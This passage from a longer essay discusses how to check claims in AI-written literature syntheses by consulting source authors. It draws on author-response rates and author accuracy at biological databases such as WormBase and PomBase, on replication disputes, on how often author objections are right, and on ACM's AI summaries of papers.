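A claim's score is p × h × a, where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, h is the harm if it is, and a is the chance that the source author can settle something that a careful reader of the paper cannot. Suppose a treatment guide gives a drug dose, with p at 5 percent and h at 100 points. If the paper describes the dosing ambiguously and a is 40 percent, the claim scores 2. If the abstract states the dose clearly, a may be 1 percent, and the score falls to 0.05. That claim still needs checking because an error could do serious harm, but any competent reader can check it. A background sentence with p at 30 percent, h at 5 points and a at 40 percent scores 0.6, which ranks it between the two.

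The survey by Wakeling and colleagues helps with the first estimate. Authors approved 83.2 percent of citations about a central element of their paper, but 52.8 percent of those about a minor element and 38.7 percent of those about background. Claims that use a paper for a side point are therefore more likely to be wrong, although they often matter less.

Some papers are also misreported far more often than others. In *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature*, researchers checked citations of papers from their own laboratory. They judged 70 percent of the citations of one paper, on folic acid and birth defects, to be inaccurate, but only 12.3 percent of the citations of the laboratory's 19 other papers, so strictness alone does not explain the higher figure. An AI system that learned from writers who often misreported a paper may well misreport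 it too, so p should be higher for claims about that paper.

The harm from a wrong claim depends on the claim's role in the text. Topaz told Retraction Watch that invented references call for retraction when they are central to a paper's conclusions, while a correction may be enough for incidental ones. The same distinction applies to misreported sources, but it won't remove many claims from the list to send to authors. Baethge and Jergas cite an earlier study by Baethge in which only 5 percent of wrong quotations were negligible for the message of the paper, while 74 percent were of intermediate importance and 21 percent of high importance.

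Pavlovic and colleagues used a simple version of this sorting in a 2021 study described by Wakeling and colleagues. They examined 7,438 citations of 27 well-known papers by members of their own team. Three team members reviewed each citation and consulted the paper's first author only if they saw a possible error. They ultimately counted 9.2 percent of the citations as wrong. This method spares authors most of the work, but it has the same weakness as Gupta and Pruthi's procedure, since authors never see errors that the first readers overlook. Sending authors a small random sample of the claims that passed would show how many errors the earlier steps miss.

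| Fault | Send it to | When to involve someone else |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Software | The named author, if an invented title has spread or the databases do not cover the field |
| The claim misreports the source | Software, to find the passage; the source author, if the passage is ambiguous or may describe earlier work | A third-party expert, if the author does not answer |
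| The claim overgeneralises | A third-party expert who reads the whole paper | The source author, if the paper does not explain why a limit matters |
| The claim matches the source but is false | A third-party expert | Software, to look up retractions; the source author, to ask about later corrections |
| The text uses an idea without credit | A third-party expert, to find the likely source | The source author, to compare the two methods |

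## Reaching authors and getting a reply

Once the claims are ranked, whoever runs the check still has to find the people who can settle them and get an answer. Biological databases have tried to do this by email since 2009. Each database discussed here covers one species, such as the fruit fly or the nematode worm *C. elegans*, and its curators cannot keep up with new papers. At WormBase, the worm database, one or two people could handle 200 to 300 papers a year on phenotypes (observable traits), while researchers published more than 700, according to Harris, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2019), in *WormBase*. The databases therefore ask authors to help with their own papers. WormBase comes closest to a consultation, because it sends authors findings extracted by software and asks whether they are right.

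### From paper to reply at WormBase

*Text mining meets community curation* (Arnaboldi, Raciti and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that WormBase launched in June 2019. A script searches PubMed, the index of biomedical literature, every day for papers that mention "elegans", and a curator approves about 1,200 of them a year for the database. Once a week, the software converts up to 50 new experimental papers from PDF to plain text. The conversion fails for 6.5 percent of papers, whose authors never get an email.

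The software then looks for eight kinds of data, such as evidence that one gene regulates another, and for the names of known genes, gene variants, strains and species. A gene counts if the paper mentions it at least twice or names it in the title. A species needs ten mentions, because a paper about worms may mention rabbits only as the source of an antibody. If the software recognises no genes, variants or engineered strains in a paper, the process stops.

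Next, the software collects the email addresses printed in the paper and compares them with WormBase's directory of researchers. It treats the first match as the address of the corresponding author, the person readers are supposed to contact. That person receives a link containing a random code that serves as a password and is known only to them and the curators.

The link opens a form that already contains the extracted findings. The author deletes wrong genes, adds missing ones using autocomplete, and ticks or unticks the kinds of data. Each page saves separately, so curators can use unfinished forms. Authors who don't finish get a reminder after one month and another after two. Arnaboldi and colleagues report that reminders raised the response rate by about 5 percent and that many authors replied shortly after receiving one.

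Before 2019, authors had to type everything into a blank WormBase form. If a paper covered more than 20 genes, they tended to enter only the few they considered most important. With the pre-filled form they submitted two to three times as many genes, but the reply rate did not immediately rise. By 2 October 2019 WormBase had received complete forms for 53 of 345 papers (15.4 percent), compared with 18.3 percent under the old system earlier that year. The new figure was bound to be low, since authors first contacted in September had not yet received either of their two reminders. Even so, the early results are better evidence that pre-filling a form makes replies more complete than that it persuades more people to reply.

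WormBase has since refined how it identifies the genes a paper studies. It now uses a statistic that estimates how important a word is to one paper within a larger collection (Davis, Zarowiecki and colleagues, *WormBase in 2022*, 2022). In *Updates to the Alliance of Genome Resources central infrastructure* (2024), the consortium to which WormBase belongs announced plans to extend similar services to its other member databases. In *Engaging the scientific community in high-quality biocuration*, Raciti, Coort and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 18 databases, journals and similar resources, and conclude that approaches to involving authors vary widely and that some groups do not involve them at all.

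### Response rates since 2009

The other databases ask for different amounts of work. FlyBase, which covers the fruit fly, asks authors to list the genes they studied and tick the kinds of data in the paper. FlyBase's *Community curation effort a big success!* reports early results, and *FlyBase: a guided tour of highlighted features* (2022) gives a later rate. The Saccharomyces Genome Database (SGD), which covers baker's yeast, sends emails every two weeks with a few simple questions, such as whether the paper describes a new function for a gene product. Its figure comes from *Outreach and online training services at the Saccharomyces Genome Database* (2017).

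PomBase, the fission yeast database, asks authors for much more. They describe each result in standardised terms, as a professional curator would, and a curator then reviews the entries. *Community curation in PomBase* (Lock, Harris and colleagues, 2020) covers the scheme's first years, and *PomBase in 2026* (Carme, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures. WormBase also runs a more demanding scheme, in which authors describe phenotypes in detail, and *WormBase 2017* reports on the pilot. *WormBase 2024* (Sternberg, Van Auken and colleagues, 2024) gives the most recent rate for WormBase's simpler form.

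| Database and task | Period | Response rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormBase: genes and kinds of data | 2009 | 39.5% | Arnaboldi and colleagues |
| | 2018 | 18% | Arnaboldi and colleagues |
| | April to September 2021 | about 26% | Davis and colleagues |
| | September 2022 to September 2023 | about 31% | Sternberg and colleagues |
| WormBase: detailed phenotypes | two years to August 2017 | 16% | *WormBase 2017* |
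| | June 2018 to August 2019 | about 10% | Harris and colleagues |
| | about 2021 | 22% | Davis and colleagues |
| FlyBase: genes and kinds of data | first year of emails | about 45% | FlyBase |
| | about 2022 | around 40% | *FlyBase: a guided tour* |
| SGD: a few simple questions | about 2017 | about 60% | *Outreach and online training services* |
| PomBase: full description of results | 2013 | 18% | Lock and colleagues |
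| | 2019 | 50% | Lock and colleagues |
| | December 2025 | 57.2% (requests accepted) | Carme and colleagues |

These rates differ in what they measure. WormBase's early figures count completed forms, while PomBase's 57.2 percent is the share of authors who accepted a request, some of whom may never finish the work. Authors also had longer to reply in some counts than in others. Differences of a few percentage points therefore mean little, but counting methods can hardly explain a range from 10 to 60 percent.

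### Why some databases get more replies

Authors reply less often when asked to do more work, at least within one community. In 2018 and 2019, just under a fifth of authors completed WormBase's simple form, while about a tenth answered its request for detailed phenotypes. WormBase sent 8,144 emails to get responses about 476 papers under the phenotype scheme, or 17 emails for each paper that got a response. The comparison is imperfect because WormBase sent the phenotype requests in large quarterly batches and included older papers. SGD's high rate is also consistent with short questions getting more answers, but PomBase's is not, since about half of its authors accept the longest task of all.

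PomBase has a small and loyal community. Lock and colleagues put it at about 2,000 researchers, who publish some 500 papers a year, and 81 percent of those surveyed in 2013 used the database daily or weekly. Many of them know the staff. In 2010 the curator Valerie Wood sent 80 to 90 authors of recent papers a Word document to fill in. GMOD's *Community Annotation September 2010 Satellite*, the notes of a meeting of database developers, reports that 80 percent responded and that she was well known in the field.

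But community size cannot explain why response rates change over time. PomBase's formal scheme started in 2012 and had a response rate of only 18 percent at the end of 2013, although Wood had earlier got 80 percent from much the same community. Habit may explain part of the later rise, since Lock and colleagues found that once a research group had taken part, it usually went on to complete most of its papers. WormBase's response rate fell by more than half between 2009 and 2018. Its blank form was tedious, but it had been just as tedious when 40 percent of authors replied, so the novelty may have worn off.

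Contacting authors early also seems to help. PomBase sends its invitations within a few days of a paper's appearance in PubMed, and participation was highest among authors contacted within three months. Later, the PhD student or postdoc who did the work may have left the laboratory. The plant database TAIR collects entries even earlier, when authors submit their papers to a journal. *Crowd-sourcing and author submission as alternatives to professional curation* (2016) reports that 87 authors supplied 2,686 entries for 98 papers this way in 2015. TAIR's director thinks this works partly because authors are most excited about publicising their work at that point. FlyBase waits until a paper has its final volume and page numbers, as *FlyBase: updates to the Drosophila melanogaster knowledge base* explains, but about 40 percent of its authors still take part.

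Authors may also be more willing to reply if they can see the results. In early 2017 PomBase began updating its website daily instead of quarterly, so an author's entries usually appeared within a week. Participation rose markedly between 2017 and 2018, and Lock and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the faster updates. WormBase's recovery to 31 percent coincided with thank-you emails, prizes and a new portal where authors can find all their papers.

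None of these explanations has been properly tested. Lock and colleagues acknowledge that PomBase changed several things at once and had no control group. An organisation that sends thousands of emails could easily assign different wordings, senders or reminder dates at random, and it would learn more from that than from comparing worm and yeast databases.

The database figures are probably too optimistic for AI syntheses. Authors who help WormBase are improving a tool that they and their colleagues use, and they know who is writing to them. Neither is true of an email about a sentence in someone else's AI-written review. The survey by Wakeling and colleagues is a closer comparison because it asked authors to judge how another paper had cited them. Only about 2 percent of those invited took part. Gupta and Pruthi's 75 percent is much higher, but the authors they wrote to had an obvious interest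 in the question. A mass mailing about routine claims is likely to get a response rate much closer to the survey's.

### When the answer takes more work

To check whether a claim is faithful to the paper, an author may only need to reread a paragraph. To explain why a limit on a finding matters, or what an ambiguous method section means, the author may have to go back to old files. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* (Müller, Ficco and colleagues, 2026) shows what to expect from such requests. Between 2017 and 2023, the team sent 377 requests to researchers who had published brain-imaging papers, for use in seven meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. They mostly wanted unpublished results, and in a few cases a clarification.

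They got a reply to 52 percent of the requests and useful information from 29 percent. In many of the other replies, authors said they no longer had the data or could not find it, or referred the team to a colleague. Some authors promised to send something and never did. The requests were still worth making, because they added 90 studies and made four of the seven projects possible. Müller and colleagues cite earlier studies, mostly of requests for raw data, in which 26 to 59 percent of requests succeeded.

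For a check of AI-generated claims, the 29 percent figure matters mainly for questions that depend on old records. Most questions about whether a claim matches its source don't depend on them, so a larger share of the authors who reply should give a useful answer. But a stranger may get a reply rate below 52 percent, because the sample was not random and the team knew some of the people it wrote to. The odds of a reply were about eight times as high when a team member knew the author personally.

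### Authors who have moved, retired or died

The address printed in a paper is often a poor choice. Journals need a corresponding author mainly to handle the submission, and senior researchers often leave that work to a junior colleague, whose university address may stop working a few years later. In the study by Müller and colleagues, the odds of a reply at the printed address were less than half the odds at a different one. This difference probably overstates the benefit of searching for a new address, because people whose new address is easy to find tend to still be active in research.

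When an email bounced, the team searched for a current address and then tried other authors, usually the senior one. The same order makes sense for a claim check. An ORCID, a permanent identifier for researchers, can help to trace an author who has changed jobs if they keep their profile up to date. It does not help if they have left research, retired or died. A co-author may still be able to answer, but if the only author has died, the claim has to go to an independent expert.

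Old papers cause a second difficulty even when the author is alive and reachable. Müller and colleagues asked about papers up to 21 years old. After they adjusted for other factors, including whether they used the printed address, a paper's age had no clear effect on whether they got a reply, but replies about older papers were less likely to be useful. The odds of getting useful information fell by about 11 percent for each additional year, so for a paper ten years older they would be about 30 percent as high.

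PomBase has had some success getting old papers curated by asking authors who were already taking part. After authors finish curating a new paper, staff often invite them to curate their earlier ones while the procedure is fresh in their minds. By February 2019, researchers had curated more than 130 papers from before 2012, some from the 1970s. PomBase's own curators still handle most of the older literature and do not send unsolicited requests for it. A literature review that cites classic studies also needs someone to check the claims that the original authors don't.

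### Choices for whoever sends the emails

The corresponding author is the natural person to contact first, using a current address. For its phenotype scheme, WormBase instead writes to first authors, who have usually done most of the experiments. PomBase lets the corresponding author pass the task to a colleague, and every email should offer that option. Writing to all the authors at once may get a faster answer, but it takes up more people's time, and each may assume that someone else will reply. If an AI synthesis cites the same person several times, one message should cover all the claims.

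The message can borrow from yeast databases and WormBase. Lock and colleagues believe people are much less likely to ignore an email that addresses them by name and comes from a named curator. The email could include a private link to a page that shows the claim, the passage software has matched to it and the surrounding text, and lets the author correct the wording. Like WormBase's form, this would save the author from having to start from nothing. It could also make them more likely to approve whatever is already there, which would affect how far to trust their answer.

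Choosing when to write to authors is harder for a review than for a database, because a review cites papers of all ages and most of its source authors are long past the three months in which PomBase gets its best response. The sender can still choose whether to email them before or after the synthesis appears. Emailing before is better for readers but delays the synthesis. One way around this is to ask authors about their main findings and the limits of those findings when a paper comes out, as TAIR does with gene functions, and to have software compare later claims with the stored answers. This would work only for new papers, and stored answers cannot cover every way an AI system might misstate a result.

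One reminder is clearly worth sending. Müller and colleagues had replies to 44 percent of their requests after the first email and to 52 percent in the end. Nearly all of the increase came from the first reminder, which brought in 28 replies from authors who had not yet responded. They sent a second reminder for 24 requests and gained only one new respondent. PomBase has had papers completed after four or five reminders, but it writes to people who expect to hear from it again, and that many reminders from a stranger would probably just annoy people.

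The database schemes do not depend on a deadline. WormBase sends its last reminder after two months, and PomBase leaves unanswered papers with their authors because many laboratories say they still intend to take part. This works for a permanent database, where a late answer is as useful as an early one. But two months is a long time for an AI synthesis that people are already reading, and a reply that late is useless for a medical answer generated on request. I would set a deadline of two or three weeks with one reminder halfway through, then send the most important unanswered claims to an independent expert and keep the link open for late replies. Müller and colleagues waited one to three months before sending a reminder, so the shorter interval needs testing.

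Whether readers can trust the result depends most on how a project treats unanswered emails. These emails may have gone to a dead address or a spam folder, and Müller and colleagues could not tell these cases from deliberate silence. Telling authors that no reply will count as approval would settle every claim by the deadline, but it might record approval from authors who never saw the email.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong and that authors answer 30 percent of the emails, whether or not the claim is right. Counting silence as approval would then mark 700 unchecked claims as confirmed, 70 of them wrong. If authors were more likely to reply about a wrong claim, and answered 60 percent of those emails, 40 of the 670 unanswered claims would still be wrong. Errors would also look more common than they are, because they would make up 18 percent of the answered claims but only 10 percent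 of the total.

The sender does not know which of these situations applies, but can get some idea by extending the trend from early to late replies, as Armstrong and Overton did for surveys. This can improve an estimate of the overall error rate but cannot confirm any individual claim, so an unanswered claim should stay marked as unconfirmed until an author or another expert has looked at it.

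## How far to trust an author's answer

An author's reply does not always settle a claim. The author may misread the question, forget details of an old study, or approve a sentence because it makes the work look important. Measuring how often authors are wrong requires checking their answers against the papers, which biological databases have done several times.

### Authors compared with professional curators

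Precision here is the share of the items an author reports that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct items that the author reports. At WormBase, a curator reviewed ten papers whose authors had returned the pre-filled form. Arnaboldi and colleagues found that the authors' gene lists had 61.8 percent precision and 82.3 percent recall, while their species lists matched the curator's exactly. Arnaboldi and colleagues also cite 97 percent precision and 72 percent recall for TAIR, the plant database.

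By these figures, more than a third of the genes that worm researchers listed for their own papers were wrong, while plant researchers made hardly any wrong entries. This is probably because TAIR's authors wrote their own entries, whereas WormBase's authors started from a software-generated list and had to delete the genes that didn't matter. For example, a researcher may borrow the "on" switch of a well-known gene to activate another gene in one tissue. The well-known gene doesn't belong on WormBase's list, but only some authors removed such genes. They knew what they had done in the experiment, but not WormBase's criteria for relevance. When authors did delete a gene, they were usually right. They removed 29 different genes from the 53 completed forms, and they had studied the deleted gene in only three cases.

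FlyBase ran the largest test. *Directly e-mailing authors of newly published papers encourages community curation* (Bunt, Grumbling and colleagues, 2012) reports on 748 papers that curators read in full after the authors had filled in a form. Authors ticked exactly the right kinds of data for 59.9 percent of the papers. Curators removed wrong genes from the entries for only 31 papers, but authors had entered no genes for 203 of the 673 papers with gene data. The curators were correcting the authors' entries as they read, so they may have missed some errors they would have caught if they had started from scratch.

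*Enriching Publications with Structured Digital Abstracts*, by Leitner, Chatr-aryamontri and colleagues, describes a stricter comparison organised by the journal *FEBS Letters*. Between March and December 2007, the journal invited 76 authors with accepted papers to list the proteins that interacted in their experiments, give a database identifier for each, and name the method that demonstrated the interaction. Three quarters agreed, and they spent an average of about an hour on the task. Three curators worked through the papers independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus, which served as the standard. In 2009, fifteen teams entered text-mining software in a contest to do the same job on 61 other papers from the journal.

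| Who did the work | Proteins: precision | Proteins: recall | Interacting pairs: precision | Interacting pairs: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best text-mining system | 74% | 55% | 53% | 34% |
| Authors | 84% | 66% | 72% | 57% |
| Curators | 96% | 89% | 93% | 83% |
| Curators using the authors' entries | 96% | 94% | 93% | 89% |

The authors missed a third of the proteins in their own papers. The curators had an advantage because the standard was their own consensus, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. Curators practise looking up protein identifiers every day, and the authors named this as the hardest part. The software is so old that its scores are a poor guide to current AI systems.

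The last row is more useful for a claim check. Curators found 94 percent of the proteins when they had the authors' entries and 89 percent when they did not, because the authors knew of some that the curators had overlooked. In the 33 papers that Leitner and colleagues examined in detail, the authors' entries led curators to drop seven wrong proteins and add 12 missing ones. This improved the result but did not save the curators any time.

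In daily use of PomBase, Lock and colleagues similarly find no difference in accuracy between authors and curators, although authors leave more out. In one case, an author recorded a yeast mutant as resistant to a chemical because it grew better than another mutant. But PomBase compares mutants with normal yeast, and by that standard the growth was unremarkable. Authors in turn notice when a curator has attached a result to the wrong mutant. Lock and colleagues conclude that authors and curators produce better entries together than either would alone.

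Curators are a fallible standard for judging authors' answers. *FEBS Letters* had some papers annotated twice. Curators from the same database agreed on 93 percent of protein identifiers, but curators from two different databases agreed on only 81 percent. Some of what counts as an author's error is therefore a difference between databases' annotation rules. But curators make few plain mistakes. *Curation accuracy of model organism databases* reports ten errors (1.58 percent) among 633 database facts checked against the literature.

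In most of these tests, authors were better at getting their entries right than at making them complete. WormBase's gene lists are the clearest exception, since they started from the software's suggestions and contained many genes the curator did not want. A source author who has to judge one sentence doesn't need to remember everything in the paper, so omissions matter less than they do for a database. They still matter when the sentence makes several statements. An author who corrects the dose in a sentence about a drug trial is probably right about the dose, but may not have checked the number of patients.

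### Pre-filled answers and narrow questions

A claim sent to an author is already written, so it resembles WormBase's pre-filled form. Arnaboldi and colleagues give some reason to worry that authors may go along with what is already filled in. For five kinds of data, they compared authors' ticks with the software's suggestions, which the authors saw, and with the curators' decisions, which the authors did not see. Authors agreed with the software more often than with the curators on three of the five and equally often on one. The largest difference was for genetic interactions, where authors agreed with the software on 89 percent of papers and with the curators on 76 percent. They also did not tick the box for about half of the papers in which curators found such interactions.

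One would expect this if some authors left the boxes as they found them. But the authors and the software may also both define an interaction more narrowly than the curators do. WormBase could test these explanations by giving an empty form to some authors, chosen at random.

At EMBO, a European life sciences organisation that publishes several journals, curators ask authors only about what the curators could not work out themselves. They label the genes, cells and chemicals in the figures of papers awaiting publication, for a collection called SourceData that now also serves to train AI models. If the species a protein came from is unclear, for instance, they ask the authors for it, or for the supplier's reference number. Abreu-Vicente, Sonntag and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating curation into scientific publishing to train AI models*, report that authors get two weeks to answer. They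 sort the replies into four kinds:

- informative: the author supplies the missing detail
- affirmative: the author confirms what the curator suggested
- corrective: the author changes it
- indeterminate: the reply does not settle the question

An informative reply is harder to give carelessly than a yes, because the author has to look something up. The last category is also worth copying, because an author who no longer remembers which cell line a student used eight years ago should be able to say so instead of guessing.

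Even professionals agree less often on questions of interpretation. When two members of the EMBO team labelled 100 parts of figures a second time, they agreed with the original curators on 99 percent of the labels for genes and proteins. Agreement fell to 72.7 percent on the role of a tissue in an experiment, which depends on how the experiment was designed. If trained curators differ that much, two authors may well differ over whether a sentence "oversimplifies" their work.

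### What authors know and what they defend

*Crowd-sourcing and author submission as alternatives to professional curation* describes the author as the person who knows a published work best and "will benefit the most from the promotion of the work". Authors' knowledge of their work is a reason to defer to them, but they also stand to gain from promoting it, which is a reason not to.

Psychologists have argued about how far to rely on original authors since large teams began repeating well-known experiments. In 2014 Daniel Kahneman proposed, in *A New Etiquette for Replication*, that anyone who repeats a study should have to consult its original authors first, because a methods section rarely contains every detail that affects people's behaviour. Replicators could reject the advice but would have to explain why. Critics replied that published work is open to anyone's scrutiny, and that researchers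 who leave essential details out of their methods section have only themselves to blame.

The replies to the first Many Labs project, in which 36 laboratories repeated 13 experiments, include two points that an outsider might have missed but can easily check. Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack had shown that the answer options in a questionnaire influence how often people report doing something. They pointed out that the replicators had reused options based on how often Germans did the activity in 1983, although people in the new samples did it about twice as often. Richard Crisp and colleagues had asked British students to imagine meeting a British Muslim. They noticed that the replicators had not recorded participants' religion, so some people may have imagined meeting a member of their own group.

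Melissa Ferguson, Travis Carter and Ran Hassin reported that seeing an American flag made people's attitudes more Republican. They accepted that the effect had not replicated, but suggested that it might have disappeared because of four years of political change, online recruitment of participants, or other tasks in the same session that mentioned the United States. They may be right, but such explanations are hard to test afterwards and let authors keep believing the original result. To their credit, the three researchers also proposed having an impartial editor weigh the original authors' objections, to guard against their own bias.

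An answer that makes the author's work look less important deserves more trust than one that makes it look better. The most convincing reply came from Monin and Oppenheimer, who had nothing to gain from it. In *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, they warned readers not to make too much of the fact that an effect of theirs had replicated in 30 of 36 attempts, because every laboratory had used the same story about a man rolling dice. Similarly, if an AI synthesis states that a drug works in all patients and the trial's author objects that it only included teenagers, there is little reason to suspect the author's motives.

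*Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022) tried to measure whether consulting the original authors improves a replication. The laboratories all repeated a study in which thinking about death had made people defend their country more strongly. Some followed a procedure prepared with the original authors' advice, and others designed their own. Across 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, the effect did not appear, with or without the advice, so the comparison could not show whether advice helps when there is a real effect to find.

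Replicators and fact-checkers need different things from an author. Someone who repeats an experiment needs to know what happened in the laboratory, including what the author left out of the paper. A fact-checker can use such details to understand an ambiguous passage or to see that a finding is weaker than it looks, but a claim that faithfully reports the paper remains faithful to it whatever the author adds.

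Authors also tend to overrate their work. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a large machine learning conference. The median author gave their own paper a 70 percent chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted about a quarter of submissions. This suggests that an author's approval is weak evidence for a claim that makes the paper sound more important than it is. The survey does not measure how well authors judge whether a claim matches their paper, since someone can be too optimistic about reviewers and still know exactly what the paper says.

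### Do authors complain too much?

Authors can also be too strict. In a 1974 survey, the journalism researchers James Tankard and Michael Ryan gave scientists a list of 42 kinds of error and asked them to mark those they found in news reports about their work. The scientists marked about six per story on average and considered fewer than one story in ten free of errors. Many of their complaints were about omitted details, but a short newspaper story can hardly avoid leaving some out. When D. Lynn Pulford repeated the survey with a much shorter list, scientists marked fewer errors, so the count depended partly on the list they were given.

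Nelson (2026), in *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?*, expects AI summaries to fare no better. Michael Nelson is a computer scientist on the board of a digital library that began to show such summaries next to authors' abstracts. He argues that people judge a summary most harshly when it is of their own work, and more kindly the further it is from their field. He thinks authors who know a machine wrote the text will find fault with its phrasing and structure even when they can find no real error. He calls his evidence anecdotal because it consists mainly of complaints on social media, where satisfied authors rarely post.

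Authors are harsh partly because their expertise lets them spot subtle mistakes that other readers miss. But an author may also wrongly reject a faithful sentence because it is clumsy or because a machine wrote it.

Authors are not always hostile to AI-generated text about their work. In *To Trust or Not to Trust*, Leblanc and Picek (2026) surveyed authors at two computer science venues that had sent them a clearly labelled AI review alongside the usual human reviews. Of 56 respondents, 83.9 percent found the AI review useful and 82.1 percent used at least some of it to revise their paper. About half reported minor inaccuracies, and 16.1 percent reported comments that were clearly wrong, misleading or irrelevant. Respondents could notice errors without dismissing the whole review. But only about a third of those invited took part, and authors may be more receptive to a review that helps improve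 their paper than to a summary that competes with their abstract.

### How often an objection is right

Even a fairly careful author will raise many false alarms if most claims are correct. Suppose that 10 percent of 1,000 claims are wrong, and that authors object to 90 percent of the wrong claims and 15 percent of the faithful ones. They then raise 90 justified objections and 135 unjustified ones, so an objection is right in 90 of 225 cases, or 40 percent. In general, if p is the share of claims that are wrong, s the share of wrong claims that authors object to, and f the share of faithful claims that they object to, then:

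share of objections that are right = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

If triage removes enough correct claims to raise p to 40 percent, the same authors make 360 justified and 90 unjustified objections per 1,000 claims, so 80 percent of their objections are justified.

Triage has the opposite effect on approvals. Authors approve 775 claims without triage, of which ten are wrong (1.3 percent), and 550 with it, of which 40 are wrong (7.3 percent). The calculation also assumes that authors judge both sets of claims equally well, but they probably catch fewer errors after triage because the remaining claims are the ambiguous ones. An approval is therefore weaker evidence for a claim that already looked doubtful than for one picked at random.

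The 90 and 15 percent are assumptions, and existing surveys do not determine them. Outside readers have found that 16.9 percent of quotations in medical texts are wrong, and 16.6 percent of the authors surveyed by Wakeling and colleagues said that a citation of their work was not appropriate. Suppose that 16.9 percent of the citations in that survey were also wrong. If authors objected to 90 percent of the wrong citations, they objected to only about 1.7 percent of the faithful ones. If they objected to half of the wrong citations, they objected to about 9.8 percent of the faithful ones. In a synthesis where 10 percent of claims are wrong, an objection would be right 86 percent of the time under the first pair of rates and 36 percent of the time under the second.

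Gupta and Pruthi's study has the same problem. Source authors overturned one third of its verdicts, and nobody knows how many of those authors were right.

Whoever runs the check can add test claims to measure how often authors object to faithful claims and how often they accept wrong ones. Some test claims would be sentences that independent readers have confirmed as faithful, and others would be copies with a deliberate error, such as a changed dose. If authors object to 15 percent of 200 faithful test claims, the margin of error is about five percentage points. No author would need to judge more than one or two test claims. The email should mention that some sentences are tests, out of fairness and because an author who finds a planted error might otherwise assume that the synthesis is full of errors.

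### Wording the question

Better wording can reduce false objections without triage. In the first example above, if authors objected to 5 percent of faithful claims instead of 15 percent, two thirds of their objections would be right, up from 40 percent.

A question can easily mislead authors. On its form, FlyBase asked authors to report antibodies they had generated, and curators later removed 15 of the 93 entered. In 12 of those cases, the authors had used the antibody in the paper but had not made it for that study. They surely knew where their antibodies came from, so they must have misread the question or skimmed it.

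A question about a claim should refer to the exact sentence and the passage shown with it, and begin by asking, "Does this passage, or anything else in your paper, support this sentence as written?" The author could answer "yes", "yes, but an important limit is missing", "no" or "I can't tell". Anyone who answers "no" or reports a missing limit should also point to the relevant part of the paper and suggest a correction. This takes a little longer than ticking a box, but it gives others something to check and discourages complaints about style.

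The next question for the author should be whether the finding still holds. If the two questions are combined, nobody can tell what a "yes" means. The AI summary of the dulaglutide trial called the drug "effective and safe". A researcher who believes that may well approve the sentence as a statement about the drug, but would have more trouble finding a passage that supports leaving out the limits on dose and duration. An author who has lost faith in an old result may also reject a sentence that reports it correctly.

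The form should have no preselected answer and should not reveal whether software has already judged the claim to be right. If Nelson is right, authors would be less critical of a sentence if they did not know that an AI system wrote it. But hiding this would be a poor way to win their trust. Among the authors surveyed by Leblanc and Picek, 89.3 percent wanted advance notice if AI would be used to review their papers. It is better to disclose that an AI system wrote the sentence and ask only about its content.

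### When answers conflict

A second author can help check an objection. If two co-authors each have the error rates assumed above and make their mistakes independently, both will object to 81 percent of wrong claims but only 2.25 percent of faithful ones. With 10 percent of claims wrong, a joint objection is right 80 percent of the time, the same as a single objection after triage.

In practice the gain from asking a second author will be smaller, because co-authors share a reputation and often the same view of their results. Still, in the NeurIPS survey, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. The sender has to ask them separately, since a junior researcher who sees the professor's answer will probably repeat it. Asking two people about every claim would waste a lot of time, so it makes sense to write to a second author only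 when the first has objected and the claim is important.

If the co-authors disagree, or if an author rejects a sentence that the passage seems to support, a third party should decide. This could be an editor or a researcher in the same field who has not worked with the authors and does not compete with them. That person should compare the claim with the paper before reading the author's reasons. Otherwise the author's answer could influence the verdict, as a pre-filled form could. The third party still needs the reasons, because they may point to a restriction elsewhere in the paper.

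The published text settles any dispute about whether the synthesis reports a paper accurately. If an author says the team also tested older patients but never reported it, the synthesis can cite this as a personal communication but should not attribute it to the paper. If the author now thinks the result was wrong, the sentence can stay as an accurate report of the paper, with a note about the author's doubts. The author should also correct the paper, since other people will go on citing it.

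A dispute about whether the finding is true may need new evidence. The *Handbook for Reproduction and Replication Studies* from FORRT, a group that promotes open and reproducible research, covers both consultation with original authors and adversarial collaboration. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. That is far too much work for a single sentence in a literature review, where reporting both positions and who holds them is usually enough.

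## Corrections to AI summaries on publishers' sites

When an author's objection to a claim on a publisher's website holds up, only the publisher can change the text. Several publishers now show AI summaries beside the papers they host. In one case, authors discovered such summaries for themselves in the Digital Library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists.

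### The ACM Digital Library

In mid-December 2025 ACM began a trial launch of "Premium", a paid edition of its library with extra features, including AI summaries of papers. Visitors who opened a paper's page saw the AI summary first and had to click a tab to read the authors' abstract. Nelson, who sits on the library's board, writes that nobody had told the board about this and that he could not recall any member suggesting it. He thinks it may have been a mistake by ACM's staff or an engineer at its software supplier, Atypon.

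Authors complained on social media, where a post by Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder drew wide attention. Another user, wilbowma, urged authors to check the summaries of their papers and report errors to ACM, either through a feedback button, which ad blockers might hide, or by emailing the library's team. The post said that wilbowma had checked several summaries and that all of them contained "subtle inaccuracies" that could easily mislead even experts. It does not quote any of these inaccuracies, so it is hard to tell how serious they were.

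ACM soon made the authors' abstract the default again. It also labelled each summary as AI-generated and added the date it was produced. In *Evolving the ACM Digital Library* (2026), Jack Davidson, who chairs the library's board, and Wayne Graves, the library's director, give the society's account. They write that many users found the summaries useful, while others worried about accuracy, overlap with the abstracts and the place of AI-generated text in scholarship. In response, ACM added disclaimers and ways to give feedback, and refined how it generates the summaries. Davidson and Graves don't mention that the summaries had displaced the abstracts, a change that, according to Nelson, everyone condemned. They also say that the board reviews major changes, but this one apparently never reached it.

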